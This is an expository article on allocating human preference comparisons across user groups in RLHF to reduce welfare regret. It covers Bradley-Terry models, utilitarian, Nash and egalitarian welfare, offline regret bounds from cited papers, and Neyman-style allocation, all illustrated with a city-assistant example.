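# Active allocation of preference queries across groups to reduce welfare regret

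## What is being allocated, and what is welfare regret?

Active allocation of preference queries is a method of collecting human feedback for an AI system that must use the same behaviour for several groups of people. The learner asks people which of two responses is better, and uses the answers so far to choose whom to ask next and what to ask them. The aim is to use a limited number of questions to find the behaviour that best serves the groups' combined interests. The method combines the statistics of paired comparisons with social choice theory, the study of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision.

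Language model developers already gather such comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well. Developers usually pool all the annotators. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that these annotators may not represent the general population, and that there is no guarantee about which annotators rate which responses.

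Suppose a city runs one assistant for questions about public services. Long-time residents, newcomers and business owners all use it, and they like different kinds of answers. The city can pay for 3,000 comparisons before it settles how the assistant will respond. The problem is how to divide this budget among the three groups.

A group is a set of people whose preferences the learner models together and whom the city counts as one party when it weighs everyone's interests. A comparison, or query, is a question asking a group member which of two responses to a prompt is better. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the assistant uses to pick a response. The learner assumes that group g's answers reflect a reward r_g(x, a), a number for how much the group likes response a to prompt x. The group value V_g(π) of a policy π is group g's expected reward over the prompts that users send and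 the responses that π picks.

Nobody observes rewards directly. The link between rewards and answers is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P_g(a beats b, given x) = σ(r_g(x, a) − r_g(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Under this model, an even split implies that two responses are about equally good, which can be wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that evaluators also split nearly evenly when they fail to notice a large but hidden difference.

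### From group values to welfare

To choose one policy for everybody, the city needs a welfare function, a formula that turns the list of group values into a single number to maximize. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, work with the isoelastic family, which for M groups with positive values v_1, …, v_M reads

W_α(v) = ( (1/M) · Σ_g v_g^α )^(1/α), for α ≤ 1 and α ≠ 0

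The parameter α sets how much a gain to a badly served group outweighs the same gain to a well-served one. At α = 1 the formula is the plain average, called utilitarian welfare. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, called Nash welfare. As α falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest value, called egalitarian welfare. Two groups with values 1 and 0.25 have a utilitarian welfare of 0.625, a Nash welfare of 0.5 and an egalitarian welfare of 0.25. The formula gives all groups equal weight whatever their size, which is a normative choice.

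Zhong and colleagues use a small example to explain why the learner should record which group gave each answer. Half of the population assigns alternatives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the first half, 62% of answers favour A over B, compared with 38% in the second. Pooling the answers gives an even split for this pair and every other pair. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers therefore scores all three alternatives alike, and chance variation may make it score A or C highest, which leaves one half with a reward of 0. A learner that keeps the groups' answers separate can learn that B gives both halves a reward of 1/2, and it picks B under Nash or egalitarian welfare.

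The example depends on the assistant having to pick one alternative permanently. A coin toss between A and C also gives each half an expected reward of 1/2, so B is no longer the only good answer if random policies are allowed. All three alternatives have an average reward of 1/2, so utilitarian welfare is the same for each of them and for the coin toss. Pooling does not always produce a tie. If the reward of B is lowered to 0.4 for both halves, about 52% of the pooled answers favour A over B, and the same share favour C over B, even though B is still the only fixed choice that gives both halves some reward.

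The reason is that, as Zhong and colleagues prove, when two equally large groups follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled majority on any pair prefers the response with the higher sum of rewards, so pooling them amounts to a utilitarian rule. The match is less close with more groups or unequal ones. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that pooled RLHF affects people's expected welfare exactly as if it answered each question by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice. Their result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the training questions match those met in use. If the city bought 60% of its comparisons from long-time residents and pooled everything, those residents would get 60% of the draws.

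The effect of allocating more queries to a group depends on how the learner uses the answers. In pooled data, extra comparisons from a group act as extra votes. When the learner keeps the groups separate and applies an explicit welfare function, extra comparisons only make its estimate of that group's preferences more accurate. Active allocation here refers to the second case.

### Welfare regret

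Suppose the city is considering three policies, with the true group values shown below. The formulas above give the last three columns.

| Policy | Residents | Newcomers | Business owners | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.20 |
| Step-by-step answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.50 |
| Full legal detail | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.550 | 0.485 | 0.30 |

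Welfare regret is the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the policy π̂ that the learner chooses once it has collected its data:

Regret(π̂) = max over π of W(V_1(π), …, V_M(π)) − W(V_1(π̂), …, V_M(π̂))

If the city ends up with short answers, its regret is 0 under utilitarian welfare, 0.063 under Nash welfare and 0.30 under egalitarian welfare. If it ends up with step-by-step answers, its regret is 0.033 under utilitarian welfare and 0 under the other two. Zhong and colleagues call this quantity suboptimality and bound it for previously collected data.

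Errors in the estimates cause regret only when they change the choice. Suppose the city has asked few newcomers and estimates the value of short answers to them as 0.45 instead of 0.20. The estimated Nash welfare of short answers rises to 0.657, so the city picks them and incurs a regret of 0.063. An equally large overestimate for business owners, 0.95 instead of 0.70, would raise the estimated welfare only to 0.555. The city would still choose step-by-step answers, so the error would cause no regret. Active allocation tries to exploit this asymmetry.

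Regret also depends on which policies count as available. If the assistant may give short answers to a random quarter of questions and step-by-step answers to the rest, Nash welfare reaches 0.570. This is slightly higher than for any policy in the table, so the regret of each of those policies increases. Zhong and colleagues use the best non-random policy as the benchmark in their guarantees for group rewards.

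Welfare regret doesn't count welfare lost while the learner is still asking questions. That suits a paid panel, whose members never have to rely on the responses they see. When real users rely on the responses the learner is trying out, the relevant measure is cumulative regret, the total welfare lost over all rounds. If the learner gave the city short answers for a hundred rounds before switching to step-by-step answers, the cumulative regret would be 6.3 in Nash welfare, even though the final policy has no regret. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) study this version in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*. In each round, the learner shows two options, all users say which they prefer, and the loss is the best attainable welfare minus the average welfare of the two policies that produced the options. They define Nash welfare as the product of the values, without taking the root. This doesn't change which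 policy is best, but it does change the size of the regret, which for short answers is 0.054 with the product and 0.063 with the geometric mean.

### What the collector decides

Each query requires choosing a group, a prompt and two responses to show. In the city's case, a question about export permits may reveal a lot about business owners but very little about how well a policy serves newcomers, who seldom ask about them. Asking any group to compare two responses that no sensible policy would give wastes a query.

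Few methods control all three choices. Ahmed and Ghasemi's algorithms choose the pair, but every user answers in every round, so there is no group to select. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) chooses the person and the prompt, but the two responses are given in advance. Zhong and colleagues use a given dataset and make none of the three choices. A result about choosing pairs therefore may not apply to choosing groups.

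Two simple rules for choosing which group to query ignore the answers. Equal shares would give each of the city's three groups 1,000 comparisons, while population shares would divide the comparisons in proportion to each group's number of users. If residents make up 70% of users, business owners 20% and newcomers 10%, the population split is 2,100, 600 and 300. Statistical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so the newcomers' estimates would be about 1.8 times as uncertain under population shares as under equal shares. Population shares suit someone who wants the average opinion of all users, but they fit badly with a welfare function that gives newcomers a third of the weight.

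Uniform collection, the usual baseline, gives each group an equal share of the queries and draws the pairs to compare at random. Active allocation also starts with some comparisons from every group, but then uses the answers to choose later queries. Many such methods rely on confidence bounds, which are limits computed from the data that contain an unknown quantity with high probability. If the bounds already rule out full legal detail as the best policy, the learner stops querying it. If the value of short answers to newcomers could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and the choice of policy depends on that value, the learner queries newcomers about short answers next.

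### The missing zero and the missing unit

The table above contains numbers that comparisons cannot determine, however many are collected. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of a group's rewards does not change its choice probabilities. Xing proves that when comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain, and some set of scores fits the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to an added constant. Each prompt has its own constant, and averaging over prompts leaves one unknown constant per group. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that added constants do no harm within one fit, but ratings from separate fits cannot simply be subtracted from each other. This warning applies to the city because it has a separate fit for each group.

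The unit is uncertain too, because a person with strong preferences who answers carelessly can produce the same choice probabilities as a person with mild preferences who answers carefully. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward weights and the noise level by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The plain Bradley-Terry formula hides this by setting the noise to 1 for everyone, whereas the model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a separate noise parameter. There is evidence that people's noise levels differ. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, the steepness with which choices responded to real differences varied sixfold between evaluators. A group of hurried annotators could therefore be mistaken for a group with weak preferences.

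How much this matters depends on the welfare function. The table shows whether the best policy can change when only the numbers used to represent rewards change.

| Change to the rewards | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one group's rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add the same constant to every group's rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Multiply one group's rewards by a positive number | Yes | No | Yes |

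Utilitarian welfare needs only a common unit across groups, while egalitarian welfare needs comparable levels because it has to identify the worst-off group. If each group's rewards are known only up to a separate shift and scale, the groups share neither a zero nor a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out these requirements for the sum and the minimum, and adds that sums of concave functions of welfare, such as square roots, need both a shared zero and a shared unit. Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each group, but the groups can use different units without changing which policy is best. The choice of units does change the size of the regret, so a figure such as 0.063 is hard to interpret unless the units are also fixed.

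In the city example, shifting or scaling the rewards can change which policy is best. Adding 1 to every reward leaves every comparison the same, but the Nash welfare of short answers becomes 1.571 and that of step-by-step answers 1.566, so the best policy changes. As the added constant grows, the geometric mean approaches the constant plus the plain average, so with a large enough constant Nash welfare is effectively utilitarian welfare. Under egalitarian welfare, adding 0.4 to the newcomers' rewards alone makes short answers the best policy. Under utilitarian welfare, doubling the newcomers' rewards changes the best policy from short answers to step-by-step ones. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding up rewards because of this sensitivity to scale, and instead use voting rules that need only each person's ordering of policies.

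Papers that do maximize welfare fix the zero and the unit by assumption, in different ways. Zhong and colleagues add one constant, C0, to every group's reward, large enough to keep all values positive. They state that C0 cancels from every comparison, that a different C0 may lead to a different best policy, and that their guarantees hold for the C0 chosen. Ding and colleagues measure how accurately the training labels reflect a person's preferences, not how much that person likes the resulting policy, and add a fixed shift, 0.5 in their experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues put zero at a random choice between the two responses. A policy can then have a negative value for someone, which they treat as harm. This suits their utilitarian objective with limits on harm but leaves the geometric mean undefined.

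Ahmed and Ghasemi build the scale from the comparisons, scoring an option for a user as twice the probability that it beats that user's favourite. The favourite therefore scores 1, and an option that never beats it scores 0. This is the only one of these reward scales that the learner can estimate directly from the answers, but it is not linear in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option whose reward is 1 below the favourite's scores 0.54, and one that is 3 below scores 0.09, so the noisiness of a user's answers still affects the score.

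Another common method sets each group's worst policy to 0 and its best to 1. This does no harm in Alamdari and colleagues' work, because their voting rules depend only on orderings. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives the usual reason for normalizing before adding values up, which is that a participant who reports very high numbers would otherwise outweigh the rest. But a group with a slight preference then counts as much as a group with a great deal at stake. The method also works badly on the city's three policies. Each policy is some group's worst, so all three score 0 under Nash and egalitarian welfare. Under utilitarian welfare, short answers drop from first to last.

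Economic theory does not single out one of these conventions as correct. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, treat people's utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and show that such a unit fixes each utility up to an added constant. But several units may qualify, and they generally give different social rankings. For preferences over gambles, summing utilities gives ordinary utilitarianism in one unit and Nash welfare in another. Choosing a unit requires a further economic or ethical argument.

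The most defensible zero point for Nash welfare is probably a fallback, meaning what each group would get without an agreement. Zhong and colleagues mention the bargaining version, which subtracts the value of each group's fallback from the value the group receives. If the fallback is itself a response, such as a referral to the city's telephone line, people can compare it with the alternatives, and the learner can estimate each group's gain over it. The city must still decide whether the telephone line is a fair starting point for everyone, including newcomers who may not speak the language.

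The choice of zero affects how the learner spends its budget as well as the final policy. A learner that sends more questions to the worst-off group must first identify that group. Under short answers, the newcomers are worst off, at 0.20. Adding 0.6 to their rewards would not change anyone's answers, but it would make the business owners the worst-off group.

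## What can be guaranteed when the data are already collected?

Active allocation is worthwhile only if it beats what a learner can do with an existing dataset. In this setting, which the RLHF literature calls offline, the learner cannot ask more questions, so it can only estimate each group's rewards, work out how wrong the estimates might be and choose a policy. Zhong and colleagues give a guarantee for this setting when the dataset records which group gave each answer.

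Their method assumes that a known function φ turns each prompt and response into d numbers, or features. These could come from the internal representation of a pretrained language model. Group g's reward is a weighted sum of the features plus the constant C0:

r_g(x, a) = θ_g · φ(x, a) + C0, where θ_g = U α_g

Each group has its own weights θ_g, but every θ_g is a mixture of the same r patterns, which form the columns of the matrix U. Without a subscript, r is the number of patterns, not a reward. The r numbers in α_g give the group's mixture. In the city example, one pattern might be brevity and another legal precision, and newcomers and business owners would weight them differently.

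The algorithm has three steps:

1. The learner fits U and every group's α_g together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. All the answers help to estimate U.
2. It builds a confidence set around each group's estimated weights. The set is narrow for features that often differed between the responses the group compared, and wide for features that seldom did.
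3. For every policy, it computes the lowest welfare that the confidence sets allow. It then picks the policy for which this worst case is best.

The third step, called pessimism, guards against estimates that are too high by chance. In the earlier example, the city overestimated the value of short answers to newcomers and wrongly chose them under Nash welfare. If the confidence set allows that value to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst-case welfare of short answers is 0.398. If the value of step-by-step answers to newcomers is at least 0.5, their worst-case welfare is 0.531, so the city correctly picks step-by-step answers.

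Pessimism also makes the regret easy to bound. Let π* be the best policy, π̂ the chosen one and Ŵ the worst-case welfare. Then

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − Ŵ(π*)] + [Ŵ(π*) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case welfare. If the confidence sets contain the true weights, the last bracket cannot be positive either, because a policy's worst-case welfare is then no higher than its true welfare. The regret is then at most W(π*) − Ŵ(π*), the gap between the best policy's true welfare and its worst-case welfare. This bound is small when the data give an accurate value for the best policy, even if they don't for every bad policy.

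### The bound

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(π̂) ≤ constant × C* × √( (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

- n is the number of comparisons per group. If the groups supplied different numbers, n is the smallest of them.
- M is the number of groups, d the number of features and r the number of shared patterns.
- The term d r² log d / M reflects the difficulty of finding r patterns among d features. It shrinks as the number of groups grows, whereas r² does not.
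- δ is the allowed probability of failure, and log(M/δ) is the price of having all M confidence sets hold at once.
- C* measures how badly the data cover the best policy, for the group where coverage is worst.

The formula for C* is

C* = max over g of ‖ Σ_g^(−1/2) E[φ(x, π*(x))] ‖

where Σ_g averages the squared and cross-multiplied feature differences over group g's comparisons. With a single feature, this has a simple meaning. Suppose the best policy's responses have an average feature value of 1, and only 40 of a group's 1,000 comparisons involve responses that differ in this feature, each time by 1. The average squared difference is 0.04, so the group's coefficient is 1/√0.04 = 5. Dividing by √1,000 gives 0.158, the same as for a group with 40 comparisons that all involve the feature. The other 960 answers contribute nothing.

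The theorem assumes that the groups' weights vary enough to reveal all r patterns, that the compared responses vary along every feature, and that n is well above d + log(M/δ). With 768 features, a common size for text representations, the city's 1,000 comparisons per group would barely meet the last condition.

Sharing patterns between groups improves the guarantee only when there are many groups. If the learner fitted each group separately, d would replace the first two terms in the bound. Ignoring constants, joint fitting therefore gives a better bound only if M exceeds roughly r² log d. With 768 features and two patterns, that threshold is about 27 groups, so joint fitting would not improve the guarantee for the city's three groups.

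Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For datasets whose coverage coefficient may be as large as C, no method can guarantee regret below the order of C√(r/n) on every problem. The guaranteed regret therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/√n as data are added. The upper bound is larger than the lower one by a factor of about √r. The proof gives every group the same n answers, so it does not show how much independent answers from many groups could help. It also fixes in advance which pairs people compare. An active learner can choose pairs that improve the coverage, so the lower bound does not limit it in the same way.

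### What the bound hides

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian versions of the algorithm all have the same bound. For each group, there is a gap between the best policy's true value to that group and its worst-case value. Regret is at most the average of these gaps under utilitarian welfare and at most the largest gap under egalitarian welfare. Under Nash welfare, it is at most the average multiplied by the ratio of the upper to the lower limit on group values. The average never exceeds the largest gap, so the proof can use the largest gap for all three.

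The common bound loses a lot of information. If the gaps are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.03, utilitarian regret is at most 0.12 and egalitarian regret at most 0.30, but the common bound is based on 0.30 in both cases. For Nash welfare, the constant is 10 if group values can range from 0.1 to 1. The three objectives can therefore have the same rate but lose different amounts from the same errors and benefit differently from the same new answers.

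The bound is also a poor guide to whom to ask. If the city had divided its comparisons by population, n would be the newcomers' 300. The guarantee would be the same as for 900 comparisons split equally, and another 1,000 answers from long-time residents would not change it. For a fixed number of queries, an equal split makes the smallest sample from any group as large as possible, so minimizing this bound would mean asking every group equally often, whatever the welfare function.

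If the learner fits each group separately, the gap for group g is of the order c_g/√n_g, where c_g is the group's coverage coefficient and n_g its number of comparisons. Suppose the coefficients are 1 for residents, 1 for business owners and 2 for newcomers. With 1,000 comparisons each, the largest ratio is 0.063. With 500, 500 and 2,000, all three ratios are 0.045, so the egalitarian guarantee, which depends on the largest ratio, improves by 29% with the same total number of comparisons. But c_g depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting data, so the learner has to find out during collection where coverage matters.

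Adaptive collection also breaks the theorem's assumption that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If earlier answers influence later questions, the learner's confidence sets must remain valid under that dependence.

### Simulations with unequal samples

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated groups in three clusters of eight. Each cluster has its own favourite response, and a compromise response gives some reward to all three clusters. In every cluster, four groups supply n comparisons and four supply 2n, where n ranges from 150 to 3,000. There are 24 features and three shared patterns, and the learner chooses among 729 non-random policies. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

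The method had lower Nash regret than all three alternatives at every sample size. One alternative fitted each group separately, and its regret fell as data accumulated. The other two pooled all the answers. One weighted every answer equally and the other gave every group equal total weight, but both still had substantial regret at the largest sample size.

The alternatives did not use pessimism, so the regret figures mix its effect with that of sharing patterns. Comparing estimation errors isolates the effect of sharing. At n = 150, the average error was 0.399 with joint fitting and 0.622 with separate fitting. At n = 3,000, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225. The theory does not predict this advantage. Without constants, the first two terms of the bound add up to about 38 for joint fitting and 24 for separate fitting, so the bound is evidently loose here.

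The theorem also gives the size of the confidence sets only up to a constant. Zhong and colleagues used a constant of 2.4 and checked it against the true weights. The sets contained all 24 groups' weights in about 99% of runs. A city working with real people could not make this check because it would not know the true weights.

Although the sample sizes are unequal, this is a mild test because each cluster includes both small and large contributors, so every kind of preference is equally common in the data. A second, harsher simulation has two groups with different preferences, one of which supplies twice as many comparisons. Pooling the answers leads to the response that is best when that group counts double. When the groups count equally, that response is about 2 percentage points worse than the best one, however much data the learner has. A version of the method that averages the groups'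 preference rates, without estimating rewards, approaches the right answer as the sample grows.

### When a minority supplies few comparisons

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train language models for their worst-off group. The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. Then, in each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest estimated value and updates the language model to raise that value.

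They also showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 70% of the minority's choices. When the majority was 10 times as large as the minority, the model predicted only 42%, worse than guessing, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

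With GPT-4 as the judge, the max-min policy's responses beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's tastes and 60% by the other's. The policy trained with a single reward model on the 10-to-1 data won 55% and 45% of the time. But Chakraborty and colleagues trained their group models on equal numbers of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on balanced data, which gave win rates of 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts.

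In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the minority made up 20% of the data and the max-min method satisfied both groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated this experiment with smaller minorities and found that the method needed a minority share of at least about 20% to serve the two groups comparably. Below that, the minority's scores fell well short of those achieved by a policy trained on the true rewards. The max-min objective gives the most influence to the group that seems worst off, so if that group has supplied few answers, training optimizes the least reliable reward estimate.

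Their remedy, which resembles the shared patterns of Zhong and colleagues, is a reward model with a common layer trained on everyone's answers, followed by a small set of weights for each group. They compared it with fully separate reward models on two tasks, using artificial preferences based on known scores. In the film-review task, the majority prefers short reviews, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the school mathematics task, the majority's score is 80% brevity and 20% correctness. The minority's score replaces brevity with Socratic explanation, which uses guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score, taken from the extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025).

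| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, separate models were better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the common layer limited a group that had enough answers of its own. The mathematics scores are also erratic. With separate models, the minority scored lower when it supplied 5% of the data than when it supplied 1%, and the gap was far larger than the reported margins of error of about 0.003. Those margins probably leave out differences between training runs,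 so the exact share at which separate models become better is uncertain.

The theory is less convincing than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state that with a shared layer, every group's error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, not the group's own number. This cannot hold for a group that has given no answers, because no data determine its weights. Zhong and colleagues' bound is more plausible, since sharing reduces only one of its terms and the smallest group sample still limits the guarantee.

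Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many comparisons it takes to identify the worst-off group. They find each group's ideal policy, subject to a penalty for departing from the original model, and compare the policies' entropy, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible responses. The number of comparisons grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group's policy and any other group's. Halving Δ would require 16 times as many comparisons. This estimate needs an extra assumption, because it relies on a lemma that the worst-off group always has the most evenly spread ideal policy, which is false in general. Suppose one group values two responses at 10 and 11, and another values them at 0 and 5. The second group is worse off under every policy, but the first has the more evenly spread ideal policy.

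### A floor for one group

A developer can serve one group as well as possible while guaranteeing another a minimum level of welfare, instead of maximizing the welfare of all groups together. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies this problem for a target group and a protected group that have both judged the same pairs of responses. The learner estimates both groups' rewards and trains a policy on r_target + λ · r_protected, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It raises λ if the protected group's estimated value is below the minimum and lowers λ if the value is above it.

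The resulting policy can fall below the floor by about as much as the protected group's estimated rewards are wrong. A cautious variant raises the floor by this possible error before training, so that the policy meets the original floor with high probability. If the data are too weak to certify any such policy, the procedure returns none. The floor requires a fixed zero point for the protected group's rewards. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring an improvement over the reference policy would avoid this need, though it is a different guarantee.

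They tested a version of the method on about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They set the floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated score to the highest available score, and training cut the shortfall from 0.239 to 0.001. This shows that the optimization works, but not that it protects anyone, because the "groups" were separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and they measured the shortfall with the same estimated rewards used for training.

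The theory is more informative about the value of each group's answers. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest possible errors in the estimated rewards of the target and protected groups, η the strength of the penalty and R an upper limit on λ. When ε₁ is small, the target group's loss is at most about

ε₁² / (2η) + R · ε₂

Halving the error for the target group cuts its term in the guarantee by three quarters, while halving the error for the protected group cuts its term by only half. As data accumulate, the target group's term shrinks as 1/n and the protected group's as 1/√n. With a large enough dataset, an extra answer from the protected group therefore tightens the guarantee more than an extra answer from the target group.

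## Which group's answers affect the welfare decision most?

Under the offline bounds, equal shares of queries are best for every welfare function, so the bounds are too coarse to help decide which group to ask next. A finer calculation shows how an error in one group's estimated value changes the estimated welfare, and how that can change which policy is chosen.

Let Ŵ(π) now be the learner's plain estimate of a policy's welfare, without pessimism, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. The chosen policy looks at least as good as the best one, so the only way to lose welfare is through errors in the two estimates:

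W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ |Ŵ(π*) − W(π*)| + |Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)|

Regret is therefore at most the sum of the welfare errors at the best policy and at the chosen one.

### Welfare sensitivity

Welfare sensitivity is how much welfare changes when one group's value changes slightly. Differentiating the isoelastic formula with respect to v_g gives

w_g = (1/M) · (W / v_g)^(1 − α)

Under utilitarian welfare the exponent is zero, so every group has sensitivity 1/M. Under Nash welfare the sensitivity is W / (M v_g), so a group with a third of another group's value has three times that group's sensitivity. Under egalitarian welfare the worst-off group has sensitivity 1 and the others have 0, if no groups tie for worst-off.

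Four groups with values 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 have a Nash welfare of 0.526. Raising the first group's value by 0.01 increases Nash welfare by about 0.0066, while the same gain for either of the last two groups increases it by about 0.0016. An overestimate of 0.01 for the first group therefore distorts the welfare estimate about four times as much as an equal overestimate for the last group.

### How to divide the budget

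When the errors are small, the error in estimated welfare is roughly the sum of the groups' errors, each multiplied by the group's sensitivity. Suppose that group g gives n_g independent answers and that its estimated value has variance σ_g²/n_g, where σ_g is the noise in a single answer. If errors are also independent across groups, then to first order

Var(Ŵ) ≈ Σ_g w_g² σ_g² / n_g

One more answer from group g lowers this sum by about w_g²σ_g²/n_g². If this reduction were larger for one group than another, moving a query to the first group would lower the sum. The reductions are therefore equal at the best allocation, so n_g is proportional to w_g σ_g. With N comparisons in total, the variance is then (Σ_g w_g σ_g)² / N.

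Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys. Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, use the same formula to estimate the integral of a function. They split the function's domain into regions, called strata, and use the known sizes of the strata as weights, where we use the sensitivities. First-order error propagation and Neyman's rule are both textbook statistics. Combining them gives a useful guide to whom to ask, but it is not a proven result about preference queries.

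Uniform collection gives each group N/M comparisons. To reach the same variance, it needs more comparisons by a factor of

M · Σ_g (w_g σ_g)² / (Σ_g w_g σ_g)²

This ratio is 1 when w_g σ_g is the same for every group, and it rises to M when only one group matters. The table gives the ratio for the four groups above, assuming equal noise. The table also includes the harmonic mean (α = −1), which lies between Nash and egalitarian welfare.

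| Welfare function | Sensitivities | Best shares of the queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 |
| Nash | 0.66, 0.22, 0.16, 0.16 | 55%, 18%, 14%, 14% | 1.47 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.19, 0.13, 0.07, 0.07 | 81%, 9%, 5%, 5% | 2.67 |
| Egalitarian | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4.00 |

Under Nash welfare, uniform collection needs about 1,470 comparisons to match the precision of 1,000 well-allocated ones. With the same number of comparisons, the better allocation makes the standard error 18% smaller. The egalitarian ratio of 4 assumes that the learner already knows which group is worst off, but identifying that group requires querying the other groups too.

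Noise can strengthen this effect or cancel it. If the first group's answers are twice as noisy as the others', the Nash ratio rises to 2.11. If each group's noise is proportional to its value, w_g σ_g is the same for all four groups and uniform collection is best for Nash welfare. A low value alone therefore does not justify asking a group more often. Under utilitarian welfare, only differences in noise justify unequal shares.

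### Choosing between two policies

The ratios above concern the welfare of a single policy, but the learner has to choose between policies. For that it needs an accurate estimate of the difference in their welfare. To first order, the error in the difference between policies A and B is

Σ_g [ w_g(A) · e_g(A) − w_g(B) · e_g(B) ]

where e_g(A) is the error in group g's estimated value under A, and the sensitivities are those at each policy. Neyman's rule still applies, but the noise that one answer adds to this difference replaces w_g σ_g.

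In the city example, short answers and step-by-step answers are the close competitors under Nash welfare. The newcomers' sensitivity is 0.84 under short answers, where they are badly off, and 0.31 under step-by-step answers. With equal noise, uniform collection needs 1.49 times as many comparisons to estimate the welfare of short answers alone. To estimate the difference in welfare between the two policies, it needs only 1.17 times as many if their errors are independent, because the sensitivities are much more even under step-by-step answers.

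Errors shared by both policies change the result again. Suppose the learner measures both policies against the same fallback, such as the city's telephone line, and misjudges how much newcomers like it. The estimated values of both policies for newcomers then shift by the same amount. If all errors were of this kind, the ratio would return to 1.49. Under utilitarian welfare, these errors would cancel completely because every sensitivity is 1/M.

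Under egalitarian welfare, the worst-off group can change with the policy. Here it is the newcomers under short answers and the business owners under step-by-step answers, so the learner must ask both groups but can ignore the long-time residents. The ratio is then 1.5, instead of the 3 from the single-policy calculation for three groups.

### When a group's value is close to zero

Under Nash welfare, the sensitivity of welfare to a group's value grows without limit as that value approaches zero, and the first-order calculation breaks down. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a simple example. One of two groups always receives a utility of 1. The other receives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its value is p and the Nash welfare is √p. If all m samples from the second group are 0, the learner cannot tell whether p is zero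 or just small, and even a small p can give considerable welfare, such as 0.1 when p = 0.01.

Getting within ε of the true welfare with failure probability δ then takes roughly

ln(1/δ) / (4ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 300. Estimating p itself near zero is easier, because the number of samples grows only as 1/ε.

Unequal weights can greatly increase the number of samples required. If the second group has weight w and the first has weight 1 − w, Nash welfare is p^w and the number required is roughly ln(1/δ) / (2ε)^(1/w). With the same ε and δ, a weight of 0.25 requires about 30,000 samples and a weight of 0.1 about 30 billion. No fixed number of samples is enough for every weight. Equal weights can also require very large samples when there are many groups, because each of ten equally weighted groups has a weight of 0.1.

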